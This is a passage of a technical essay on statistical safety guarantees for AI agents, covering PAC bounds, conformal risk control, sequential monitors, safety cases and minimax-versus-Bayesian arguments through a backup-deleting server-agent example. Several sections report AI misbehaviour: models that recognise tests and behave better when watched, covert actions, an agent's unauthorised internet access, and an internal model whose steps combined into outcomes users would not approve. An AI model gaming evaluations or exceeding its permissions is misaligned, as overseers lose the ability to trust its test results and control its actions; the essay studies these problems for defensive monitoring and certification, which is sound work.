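| EXP3 | The assumption that losses are recoverable | Deletes with probability 1/3 if this is its first decision |
| Worst-case expectation, hazard probability from 0 to 1 | The payoff for refusing | Refuses |
| Delegative reinforcement learning | An advisor who never enters a trap | Leaves the decision to the advisor |

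A PAC bound on the whole log has the same flaw as the first Bayesian agent. After about 100,000 harmless commands of other kinds, it would let the agent delete the folder, even though a deletion is not a random draw from those commands. The conformal controller's "eventually safe" condition fails if the missing backups keep causing losses, because no setting can then bring the average loss back down.

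The Bayesian agent with a separate rate for deletions always reaches a decision, but that decision depends on its prior probability of disaster. If the prior is 0.00001, deleting the folder has an expected payoff of about 9, compared with about 7 for asking, so the agent deletes it. If the prior is 0.001, it asks. We cannot tell from the log which prior is better, and if these are the only copies, the agent with the lower prior loses 100,000.

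The agents that ask or refuse avoid this loss without a prior, but their guarantee depends on the payoffs in the table being right. Asking is worth at least −5 only if the person answers correctly. If an operator wrongly approves one in 1,000 dangerous deletions, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of a hundred such requests will lead to the loss of something irreplaceable.

Refusing may not be safe either. If the disk fills up, the server may corrupt the live data, and then the backups are needed. Suppose that deleting the folder is ruinous if it holds the only copies, that refusing is ruinous if it does not, and that nobody is available to ask. This is the same problem as the two-environment example. A Bayesian agent will follow its prior, and an agent without a prior can do no better in the worst case than toss a coin.

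## Language-model agents on long tasks

Most of the guarantees so far cover the next command. A language-model agent may run hundreds of commands to finish one task, such as moving a website to a new server, and each command depends on what the earlier ones returned. The developer has to choose whether a guarantee covers a command, a task or an entire deployment.

### Step, task or deployment

A log of 1,000 harmless commands gives a 95% upper bound of 0.003 on the hazard rate per command. If the true rate is 0.003 and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one hazardous command in a 100-step task is

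1 − (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26.

Keeping the risk per task at 5% would require a rate of about 0.0005 per command, and certifying that rate takes about 6,000 harmless commands.

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) notes that each step of a task depends on the context that earlier steps created, so the steps are not independent and standard PAC theory does not apply directly. For example, a server agent that mistakes the live server for a test machine may run 30 hazardous commands in a row. If tasks have 100 steps and the average hazard rate is 0.003 per step, the risk of at least one hazardous step in a task could be as low as 0.3%, if every step of a few tasks is hazardous, or as high as 30%, if no task has more than one hazardous step.

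The developer can avoid this problem by treating each task as a single case. Opoku and Banahene (2026) prove in *ToolChain-CRC* that conformal risk control then needs only the tasks to be exchangeable, so the steps within a task can depend on each other in any way.

Counting tasks instead of commands reduces the sample size. If the 1,000 commands came from ten tasks, the developer has only ten cases. The zero-failure bound for ten harmless tasks is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 0.26, the same as before, but it no longer depends on the steps being independent. A bound of 0.003 per task would take 1,000 harmless tasks, or 100,000 commands.

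The developer also has to decide what counts as a failed task. Opoku and Banahene show that checking only the final answer can miss earlier failures. For example, the server agent may correctly report that it has freed enough disk space after deleting the only backups. If 1% of tasks end in a visibly wrong answer and another 4% have an earlier failure that the final answer doesn't reveal, the true failure rate is 5%, but calibration on final answers would count only the 1%. In their experiments, which included document retrieval and a live tool-using agent, calibration on whole runs kept the risk below its target, while calibration on final answers could miss retrieval and tool failures.

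Checking an agent's actions one at a time can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model whose actions could each look acceptable but together led to an outcome its users would not have approved.

A whole deployment is harder to calibrate than a single task, because it usually happens only once. If each task has a 0.003 risk of harm, 1,000 independent tasks have a 95% chance of including at least one harmful one. The developer can calculate the risk for the whole deployment from the risk per task, or monitor the agent as it works.

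### Experiments with calibrated agents

An early test of whole-task calibration used KnowNo, a robot system introduced in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). A language model proposes several next steps and gives its confidence in each. Conformal prediction uses these confidences to select a set of the proposed steps. If the set contains only one step, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

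For tasks with several steps, the score of a calibration task is the model's lowest confidence in a correct option at any step. For example, confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8 give a score of 0.4. The system picks a threshold that enough of the calibration tasks reach. If a new task's score also reaches the threshold, the correct option is in the set at every step. The robot's own actions do not invalidate this argument. As long as every set contains the correct option and the person answers correctly, the robot follows the same kind of correct path as in the calibration data.

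The researchers calibrated on 400 examples, which took about four hours to label in the multi-step setting. They then ran 50 trials in which a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's partly unknown preferences. They also tested a mobile robot in an office kitchen, where each task needed only one decision.

| Test | Target | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
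| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting food, uncalibrated sets tuned to match | – | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of trials |
| Sorting food, never asking | – | 41% | 38% | None |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |

The plans met their targets, but the sorting test had only 50 trials. Its standard error was about 6 percentage points, so it could easily have missed a modest shortfall. The guarantee also covers only the choice of plan. In the kitchen, the robot failed to carry out some correct plans, so it completed only 76% of its tasks.

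The robot needed help in nearly every sorting trial to reach a 75% success rate, and 75% is far too low for most safety purposes. Longer tasks would require even more help. If the steps were independent, guaranteeing 95% success on a 100-step task would require a threshold that excludes the correct option in only about one step in 2,000. Such a low threshold also lets in many wrong options, so the agent has to ask for help more often. A weaker language model also leads to more requests for help. When Ren and colleagues repeated the kitchen test in simulation with GPT-3.5, the plans still met the target, but the system asked for help 86% of the time.

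*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead calibrates single steps, for agents that operate a phone. One model estimates the risk of each proposed tap, swipe or text entry, and the system blocks actions whose estimated risk is above a threshold set by conformal risk control. A second model reviews blocked actions and recommends asking the user, reconsidering or stopping. With 1,075 calibration cases and a limit of 5%, the system stayed well within the limit at the calibrated threshold. When the researchers replaced the second model with a fixed rule, the system exceeded the limit at every threshold they tried.

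They also tested the system on 150 harmful tasks, which included requests for harmful actions, misleading on-screen messages and situations where the agent could make a dangerous mistake. The harm rate was 4.37%, and the over-intervention rate, which measures unnecessary interruptions, was 19.23%. On 150 benign tasks, the over-intervention rate was 0.42%.

The low harm rate is weak evidence that the safeguard works, because AutoGLM, the phone agent it was built around, had a harm rate of only 3.58% without it. The clearer gain was in the share of tasks the system handled correctly, which rose from 44% to 80%. Feng and colleagues wrote the test tasks separately from the calibration data, so the theorem does not cover those tasks. Because risk adds up over the steps, a 5% limit per action is loose for long tasks.

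### Alarms that can be checked after every step

A monitor collects evidence while the agent works and can stop it partway through a task. Ordinary significance tests are designed to be used once, at a planned moment. If a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm at that moment, each repetition adds another chance of one. A monitor that repeated the test after every command indefinitely would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

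An e-process avoids this. It behaves like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets against the claim that the agent is working normally. If the claim is true, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This follows from Ville's inequality, which also underlies the Bayesian guardrail's bound. Because the bound holds for all steps at once, the monitor can check the capital after each step and stop at any time.

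*E-valuator* (2025) applies this to language-model agents. A verifier model scores the run after each step. As *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) explains, the capital after t steps is

Mₜ = (probability of the scores so far in a failed run) / (probability of the same scores in a successful run).

Suppose a checker flags 1% of the server agent's commands in normal tasks and 10% in tasks that are going wrong, independently for each command. Each flag multiplies the capital by 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each unflagged command multiplies it by 0.90/0.99 ≈ 0.91. In a normal task the average factor is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × (0.90/0.99) = 1, so the bet is fair. With α at 0.05, the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 20.

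| Commands | Flagged? | Capital afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | No | 0.62 |
| 6 | Yes | 6.2 |
| 7 to 10 | No | 4.2 |
| 11 | Yes | 42, so the alarm sounds |

If a task is going wrong from the start, the alarm goes off after an average of between 21 and 37 commands. That could be soon enough to catch a slow data leak but not to prevent the deletion of a backup.

The guarantee limits false alarms to at most 5% of normal tasks, but it does not limit missed dangers. If harmful commands look normal to the checker, the capital shrinks and the alarm may never sound. *Learn then Bet* (2026) therefore trains the monitor both to control false alarms and to detect failures.

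Detecting a failure also does not ensure that stepping in will help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) studies interventions made when a critic model predicts failure, such as undoing the agent's last action and letting it retry. Suppose 70% of tasks would succeed without intervention, and the critic flags 80% of the tasks that would fail and 20% of those that would succeed. If intervening rescues 15% of the flagged failures but ruins 30% of the flagged successes, it rescues 3.6% of all tasks and ruins 4.2%.

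The probabilities in the ratio also have to be estimated from past runs, and errors in the estimates can weaken the guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes a version of the guarantee that holds only with high probability over the calibration sample.

*ProbGuard* (2025) tries to predict unsafe behavior. It models the agent as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and learns the transition probabilities from past runs. Its PAC proof divides the tolerated failure probability equally among the states, much like the union bound over policies. The steps no longer have to be independent, but the model's states must capture everything in the agent's history that affects what it does next.

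### Watching a whole deployment

Over a long deployment, the gambler's early losses delay detection. After 1,000 normal commands, the capital in the server example is typically around 10^−31. If the agent then starts to go wrong, the capital takes more than 500 further commands to reach 20.

The monitor can respond faster if it divides its initial capital of 1 into 10,000 equal bets and starts one at each of the first 10,000 commands. The bet that starts when the trouble does has no losses to recover, so it only has to grow from 0.0001 to 20, which takes about 85 to 100 commands on average. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of monitoring as change-point detection, which aims to detect a change quickly while limiting false alarms.

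A conformal test martingale tests whether cases are exchangeable, so it does not need a model of what failure looks like. For each new case, it computes a p-value, which is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score. If the cases are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The monitor can then bet that small p-values will be too common, for example by multiplying its capital by 1/(2√p) each time. This factor averages 1 when the p-values are evenly spread. A typical p-value of 0.5 lowers the capital by 29%, while a value of 0.001 multiplies it by about 16, and two such values in a row multiply it by 250.

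A developer can therefore test during use whether exchangeability, the assumption behind a conformal guarantee, still holds. But harmless changes also break exchangeability. If users start asking the server agent for more database work, the test may raise an alarm even though the agent handles databases as safely as before.

*WATCH* (2025), by Drew Prinster and coauthors, uses weighted conformal martingales, which reweight past cases to match mild changes in the mix of inputs so that these changes do not count as evidence against the agent. The alarm is meant for changes that reweighting cannot explain, such as database commands becoming more hazardous or a kind of command that never appeared in the earlier data.

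The same mathematics helps auditors test an agent before release. They often choose their next test after seeing earlier results, and stop when they have found enough. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses e-values, the single-test counterparts of e-processes, because they limit false alarms however the auditor picks tests and decides when to stop.

### New versions and missing labels

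When a developer updates the model, the old log does not show how the new agent behaves. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* acknowledges that its probabilities must be estimated again from fresh runs after each update. For the server agent, 1,000 fresh tasks of 100 steps each would be 100,000 commands. A person who supervises 1,000 commands a day would need 100 days, and the developer may have released another version by then.

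Opoku and Banahene suggest giving more weight to old runs that resemble current ones, and measuring how much information remains by the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If ten of 100 old tasks have a weight of 9 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 36. A low effective sample size suggests that the threshold is fragile. Even with a high one, the agent may fail in a way that appears in none of the old runs.

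Another option is to generate new data by replaying old conversations with a candidate model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, uses this method to estimate how often a model will misbehave after release. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, a post about the work, the researchers tested it on GPT-5.4. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a method based on deliberately difficult prompts.

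That is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it is not an upper bound on harm. Agents that use tools are the hardest case because the simulation has to imitate the files, networks and earlier tool results that their behaviour depends on. A replay that starts at step 50 also puts the new model in a situation that the old model created and that the new model might never have reached.

Fresh data are of little use unless reviewers can tell which tasks caused harm. Suppose they notice each harmful task with probability d. If 1,000 logged tasks all appear harmless, the upper bound on the rate of harmful tasks is about 0.003/d instead of 0.003. If reviewers notice 40% of harmful tasks, the bound is 0.0075. If d could be close to zero, the log gives no useful bound.

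The annotators of the phone benchmark could not use later events when they labelled a step, which prevents the labels from leaking information about the future. A limit based on these labels therefore covers only harm that someone could recognise at the time of the action, and misses harm that becomes apparent only later.

Late labels also slow alarms and online methods such as the conformal controller. If the server agent runs 1,000 commands a day, labels take 30 days to arrive, and the hazard rate suddenly rises to 0.01, the agent will run about 300 hazardous commands before any labels from after the change arrive.

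### Agents that recognise tests

A model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Its test results are then not exchangeable with its behaviour in use, because exchangeable cases must all have the same distribution, and so the same probability of harm. A test task and a real task with identical commands could still differ in their probability of harm if some other detail reveals which is the test.

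Suppose the server agent causes harm in 2% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and causes no harm in those. Its harm rate in tests is then 0.2%. A developer who sees it complete 300 test tasks without causing harm would calculate a 95% upper bound of 1%, which is half the true rate. The agent has a 55% chance of passing all 300 tests, compared with 0.2% if it behaved the same way in tests as in use. More tests of the same kind don't correct the error, because they only bring the estimate closer to 0.2%.

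If the developer knew that the agent recognises at most 90% of tests and behaves normally in the rest, dividing the bound by 0.1 would give a valid limit of 10%. But recognition is hard to measure, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

OpenAI says that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results, and cites work on its own o3 model and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, gives second-hand figures for both. When researchers suppressed an internal signal in Sonnet 4.5 that distinguishes tests from conversations, the model mentioned being tested in between 0% and 40% of cases, down from about 80%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Training o3 against covert actions reduced them from 13% to 0.4% but raised evaluation awareness from 2.3%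 to 4.5%. Some of the drop in covert actions could therefore come from o3 getting better at recognising tests.

Tests based on real use are harder for agents to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, simulated deployments produced a level of measured test awareness much closer to that in real traffic than traditional tests did. However, according to a comparison by OpenAI, simulation represents only risks that occur above a certain frequency in current traffic, while traditional tests can target extremely rare behaviour. To test for a rare disaster, a developer may have to choose between a realistic test that never reaches the dangerous situation and an artificial one that the agent might recognise.

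### The evidence in OpenAI's safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called such cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), lists the evidence behind them. Before employees can use a model outside its research sandbox, OpenAI tests it for specific failures and replays records of internal programming work to measure how it tends to behave. It monitors all internal use of its frontier models. Before public release, it adds more evaluations,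 automated attacks and, for the most capable models, tests by outside organisations.

This evidence consists of test results, observed frequencies and incident records, with no proved limit on the probability of harm. Some of the figures are response times. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. In a September 2026 incident, monitoring detected an agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. Such figures help to estimate how much damage an agent could do after detection, but not how many incidents the monitor misses, because nobody can count those.

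OpenAI's experience with its long-running internal model shows a similar limit. The company paused access after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured. It then added safeguards and replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and reviewers judged all the missed cases to be of low severity. This is good evidence that the safeguards work on known problems. But the company chose these situations because the model had misbehaved in them, so they are not a random sample of future tasks and cannot support a PAC or conformal bound for those tasks.

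OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) groups the company's methods into fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers actively search for failures. Monitoring comes closest to a sample of real use, but user conversations are private, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, independent researchers generally cannot see the most informative evidence. The company found that simulations based on WildChat, a public collection of chats, can also predict misbehaviour, which gives outsiders a partial substitute.

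To certify with 95% confidence that an agent causes harm in fewer than one in 10,000 long tasks, a developer would need to run the same version of the agent on about 30,000 such tasks without it causing harm.

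## Whether worst-case methods remove the prior

A developer who certifies an agent by running 30,000 harmless tasks never states a prior, and the theorems behind the common Bayesian reply don't prove enough to show that the developer has one anyway. Bayesians who make this reply rely on a theorem for each of three claims: that a worst-case optimal rule is the best response to some prior, that any rule worth using is Bayesian or close to it, and that no method can learn without favouring some environments over others.

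### The prior behind a minimax rule

With the original payoffs, the server agent's regrets were 0 and 100 for acting, 3 and 5 for asking, and 10 and 0 for refusing, with the benign case first. An agent that must pick one option asks, and its regret is at most 5. It can do better by randomising. If it asks with probability 5/6 and otherwise refuses, its expected regret is

benign: 5/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 10 ≈ 4.17, and hazardous: 5/6 × 5 + 1/6 × 0 ≈ 4.17.

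Now suppose an opponent chooses the probability p that the command is hazardous, and the agent knows p. The expected regrets are 100p for acting, 3 + 2p for asking and 10 − 10p for refusing, and the agent chooses the option with the smallest. To make that smallest regret as large as possible, the opponent chooses the least favourable prior, p = 7/12 (about 0.58), where asking and refusing tie at 4.17.

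The two calculations give the same number because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies when the agent can randomise and both sides have finitely many options. The theorem needs further conditions when either side has infinitely many options, and some of these problems have a sequence of increasingly unfavourable priors but no worst one.

The randomised rule is therefore a Bayes rule for a prior of 7/12, but it is not the only one, because asking, refusing and every mixture of the two have the same average regret at that prior. A Bayesian with this prior could always refuse, and would then have a regret of 10 whenever the command was benign. The randomised rule limits regret to 4.17 in both cases by balancing them against each other, which the prior does not require.

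A least favourable prior also differs from a belief because, as Lim and Park point out, it depends on the criterion and on the available rules. If the agent maximizes its worst payoff instead of minimizing regret, every p from 7/12 to 1 is least favourable. If it minimizes regret but also has the emergency repair from earlier, worth −20 or 20, the least favourable p drops to 27/52, or about 0.52, even though having a repair tool is no evidence about whether the command is hazardous.

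The prior can depend on how much data the agent plans to collect. *On the Bayesness, minimaxity, and admissibility of point estimators of allelic frequencies* (2015) derives a minimax estimate of how common a gene variant is, using a Beta prior whose parameters grow with the sample size. For a hazard rate estimated from N commands under squared-error loss, both parameters are √N/2. A designer who plans to log 1,000 commands has to start as if the agent had already logged about 32 imaginary commands, half of them hazardous. A designer who plans to log a million has to start with 1,000 imaginary commands.

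The guarantee holds even if nobody believes the least favourable prior, but acting as if one believed it can lead to a bad choice. In an example that Lim and Park take from Jörg Stoye, 1,000 patients received one treatment and 55% recovered, while 100 received another and 99% recovered. The minimax regret rule picks the treatment whose successes exceed half its patients by the larger number. That number is 50 for the first treatment and 49 for the second, so the rule picks the first. Lim and Park prove that every least favourable prior for this problem assigns probability 1 to the two success rates differing by one fixed amount, here about 2.3 percentage points. The observed difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2.

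The regret guarantee still holds, because it averages over all the data that might have arisen. It assumes that a fair coin assigned the treatments, and a fair coin would almost never split 1,100 patients so unevenly. Someone who has these data should still ignore the rule. Lim and Park's simulations also show milder conflicts between the minimax rule and a standard test, which are not negligible when success rates are close to 0 or 1.

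One alternative is to wait for the data, construct a confidence region, and choose the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff within it. After 1,000 harmless commands, the server agent would consider hazard rates up to 0.003. Its worst expected payoff is then 9.67 for acting and 6.96 for asking, so it acts. To call this rule optimal in advance, the designer needs a probability distribution over the data that might arrive, but not a prior over hazard rates.

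### Rules that no other rule beats

A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem says that, under certain conditions, every admissible rule is a Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of such rules.

We can see why by plotting each option in the regret table as a point, with its regret in the benign case as x and in the hazardous case as y. Acting is at (0, 100), asking at (3, 5) and refusing at (10, 0). Randomising between them gives every point in the triangle they form. The admissible rules lie on the lower left edge, which runs from acting to asking to refusing. Every point on this edge lies on a straight line that has the whole triangle on one side. The line through asking and refusing is 5x + 7y = 50. Dividing by 12 turns the coefficients into the weights 5/12 and 7/12, which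 are again the least favourable prior.

Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) prove the general version in *Bayes with No Shame* for finitely many environments with finite risks. For infinite classes, *Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) requires the class to be compact, as the set of hazard rates from 0 to 1 is if it includes both endpoints. It also requires each rule's risk to vary continuously across the class, and the set of achievable risks to include its lower boundary. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) describes how Lucien Le Cam later relaxed several of Wald's original conditions.

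The theorem gives a reason to avoid some natural estimates. After 1,000 harmless commands, the observed hazard rate is 0. Suppose a forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happens. A forecast of 0 then has an infinite loss if the next command is hazardous. Polson and Zantedeschi show that the estimate from a Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior, here 0.5/1,001, has a lower expected loss than the observed rate at every true rate strictly between 0 and 1.

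But admissibility rules out very little. Always refusing is admissible, since it is the best rule for an agent certain that every command is hazardous, and so is always acting. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) studies problems in which even unlimited data would not reveal the better treatment, and proves that every decision rule is then admissible. The server agent faces a similar problem when its log contains no deletions and it has to decide about the backups.

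*Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020) shows that when predictors are judged by their average loss over an unlimited time, none is admissible unless one has zero loss in every environment in the set. This is because a predictor with nonzero loss in some environment can be mixed half and half with that environment's own probabilities, which removes the loss there and adds none elsewhere. The paper also shows, with no conditions on the set, that for every predictor, some Bayesian mixture of at most countably many environments does at least as well in every environment in the set.

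These theorems establish that a suitable prior exists, but not that the designer knows it or that it is accurate. Polson and Zantedeschi note that a rule can be admissible at every sample size while being Bayes for a different prior at each one. The estimate with the √N/2 parameters is an example.

### Coverage when the prior is wrong

Suppose a model assigns every command a one in a million chance of being hazardous, when the true rate is one in ten. A Bayesian who trusted the model would be 99.9999% sure that each command was benign, but would be right only 90% of the time.

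Conformal prediction can use this model with nine labelled commands for calibration and a coverage target of 80%. In 77% of calibration sets, at most one of the nine commands is hazardous. The threshold is then very low, and the prediction set contains only "benign", which is right 90% of the time. In the other 23%, the threshold is high enough to include both labels, so the prediction set is always right. Overall coverage is about 92%, which is above the target even though the model is wrong by a factor of 100,000.

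The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, so it needs no prior, but it assumes exchangeability, which a Bayesian can restate in terms of priors. Bruno de Finetti proved that an infinite exchangeable sequence of harmless and hazardous commands is distributed as if someone had drawn a hazard rate from some distribution and then drawn each command independently at that rate. The distribution of hazard rates can be called a prior, but the coverage guarantee holds for every such distribution, so nobody has to know which one is right.

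A designer can therefore use a prior without making the guarantee depend on it. Polson and Zantedeschi describe a general method that keeps only the procedures that meet the requirement in every environment, then chooses the one with the best average under a prior. A bad prior then loosens the result but doesn't invalidate it, as with the reference distribution in a PAC-Bayes bound.

### What no-free-lunch theorems rule out

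Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give an example in which someone guesses on each of three mornings whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible sequences of breakfasts. Every method of guessing makes no mistakes in one sequence, one mistake in three sequences, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the remaining one. On average over the eight sequences, every method is wrong half the time.

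*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves a general version by counting. Among all the ways to label the 1,000 logged commands and one new command, half of those that agree with the log make the new command hazardous, whatever the log contains.

Counting every labelling equally is itself a strange prior, though. It treats the label of each command as an independent toss of a fair coin. After 1,000 harmless commands, it still gives the next command a 50% chance of being hazardous. The Beta(1, 1) prior, which is uniform over hazard rates instead of labellings, puts that chance at 1/1,002. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the uniform distribution over labellings amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that some learners do better than others on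 average under a prior that favours simple labellings.

This objection does not affect another version of the theorem, because that version involves no averaging. In it, for every learning algorithm, there is a distribution of data on which the algorithm will probably have a high error rate. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites this version from a textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David.

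PAC bounds and conformal prediction are consistent with this because neither promises a low error rate. PAC bounds measure the error of a given system, and conformal prediction enlarges the system's prediction sets until they are reliable. Even with the 0.003 limit from the server log, every kind of command missing from the log could be hazardous, as long as those kinds together make up at most 0.3% of use.

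A good track record does not remove the need for assumptions either. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count to whole problems and find that, however many a learner has solved, the possible solutions to the next one are as evenly divided as before. They conclude that some bias must come from outside the data, and propose favouring predictors that are easy to specify with the information already at hand. No computer can run their ideal method exactly, but they prove that another predictor can beat it only to the extent that the other predictor has information about the data built into it.

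Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a more modest conclusion. Many standard algorithms take both data and a model chosen by the user, and it is enough to show that they do well relative to whatever model they are given. Choosing a model still requires judgement, but it is less demanding than choosing a prior because the designer only has to say which environments are possible, not how probable each one is.

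### Where Bayesian and worst-case results meet

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states the equivalence mentioned at the start. If the class is countable and the prior gives every environment positive weight, average regret under the prior shrinks to zero exactly when regret in each environment does. The earlier ε/w argument shows that regret in each environment shrinks to zero if the average does. For the converse, suppose regret lies between 0 and 1, and choose finitely many environments that together have 99% of the prior weight. If regret shrinks to zero in each of them, the remaining environments can add at most 0.01 to the average. The same argument works for any share below 100%, so the average shrinks to zero too.

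The essay adds that the best policy under any such prior learns the whole class, and that the equivalence also holds for infra-Bayesian hypotheses. These results don't help with a class that contains traps, where a dogmatic prior can prevent learning.

Kosoy claims more broadly that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have vanishing Bayesian regret for some natural prior. She includes deep learning, although nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for it. If the prior did not have to be natural, an algorithm that had learned only one environment would qualify, using a prior that assigned that environment probability 1. Even if Kosoy is right, a designer would not know which prior matched a given network's behavior, or how much harm the network would do before its regret became small.

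In *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, Snell and Griffiths (2025) found a connection between the two methods that holds with finite data. If all possible losses are plotted from smallest to largest over the interval from 0 to 1, the average loss is the area under the curve. Each logged loss gives the height of the curve at one point, but not where in the interval that point is. Bayesian quadrature estimates an area from a few known heights, using a prior over curves.

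Snell and Griffiths remove this prior by taking the worst curve that fits the known heights. It jumps to the next logged loss immediately after each point, and to the largest possible loss, B, after the last one. If the losses are independent draws from one continuous distribution, the unknown points are like n random cuts in the stick, whatever that distribution is. The average loss is then at most

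L⁺ = U₁ℓ₁ + … + Uₙℓₙ + Uₙ₊₁B,

where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the logged losses in increasing order and the U's are the lengths of the pieces. Each piece has an average length of 1/(n + 1), so the mean of L⁺ is the sum of the losses plus B, divided by n + 1. This is the formula for conformal risk control.

The full distribution of L⁺ contains more information than its mean. For the server log, all the losses are 0 and B is 1, so L⁺ is the length of the last piece. Its mean is 1/1,001, the limit from conformal risk control. The probability that it exceeds x is (1 − x)^1000, so its 95th percentile is 0.003, the same as the zero-failure PAC bound.

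Snell and Griffiths propose choosing the agent's setting so that L⁺ is below the target with 95% probability. They ran 10,000 random trials per experiment to compare this with conformal risk control and a method based on Hoeffding's inequality. The table shows how often the true or measured risk exceeded its target, with the average size of the prediction sets in brackets.

| Experiment | Conformal risk control | Hoeffding | Snell and Griffiths |
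|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated losses, 10 calibration cases | 21.2% | 0% | 0.03% |
| Simulated intervals, 200 cases | 46.2% (7.99) | 0% (14.29) | 3.4% (9.50) |
| Objects in photographs, 1,000 cases | 45.1% (2.92) | 0% (3.57) | 5.4% (3.04) |

Conformal risk control did not violate its guarantee, because that guarantee covers only the average over trials. The new method stayed close to or below the intended 5% and produced much smaller sets than the Hoeffding method did. It still needs independent data from an unchanged distribution and a correct value of B.

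The server example is a counterexample to Snell and Griffiths' suggestion that any rational Bayesian with a sufficiently flexible prior would accept their bound. After seeing the same log, an agent with the earlier Beta(50, 50) prior puts the hazard rate at 0.045, well above 0.003. The two figures differ because Snell and Griffiths, as they acknowledge, infer the positions of the cuts only from the order of the losses, while this agent also uses the values of the losses.

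Conformal prediction can also be interpreted using imprecise probability. Caprio (2025), in *Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI*, treats the conformal p-value of each possible outcome as a measure of its plausibility. Under certain conditions, these values define a credal set, and the conformal prediction set is the smallest region to which every distribution in that credal set gives enough probability. Under some further conditions, if the score comes from a Bayesian model, this region approaches the model's own prediction region as data accumulate.

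One condition is that some outcome has a plausibility of 1. The earlier example with nine labelled commands does not meet it. For a new command with an estimated hazard probability of 25%, "benign" has a p-value of 0.4 and "hazardous" has 0.2. If these are upper limits on the two probabilities, no distribution satisfies both, because the limits add up to only 0.6 and the probabilities must add up to 1. The prediction set's coverage guarantee still holds because it does not depend on this interpretation.

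### The judgements that remain

Even without a prior, the designer has to make several choices, and data can check some of them better than others.

| Judgement | Where it matters most | What data can show |
|---|---|---|
| Class of environments | Minimax regret, infra-Bayesian learning | That every member predicts badly, but not that the class contains the truth |
| Loss and its upper limit | All the methods | That a loss exceeded the limit, but not that none ever will |
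| Calibration population | PAC bounds, conformal prediction | That new cases differ from old ones, after some delay |
| Credal set | Worst-case expectation | That observed frequencies fall outside it, if the event repeats |
| Menu of options | Minimax regret | How the options turn out, but not which ones to compare |
| Safe option | Conformal policy control, asking for help | How safe it is in familiar situations |

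For example, under the calm model, at most 1% of commands are hazardous. If 25 of the next 1,000 were hazardous, the designer could safely reject the model, since the chance of this under it is below 1 in 10,000. A prior can fail in the same way. Under the Beta(1, 999,999) prior, the chance of two hazardous commands in the first 1,000 is one in a million. Both checks work because commands repeat and people notice the hazards. The designer can't test a credal set or a prior this way if it concerns whether one particular folder holds the only copies of the backups, but could look for other copies.

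Choosing the loss involves both facts and values. A designer can learn from a log how long it takes to restore a lost file, but not how many finished jobs would make up for losing it. Choosing the menu of comparison options also involves values. If the menu includes the reckless shortcut, the agent has to count the gain it missed by not taking it as regret, and data can't settle whether it should.
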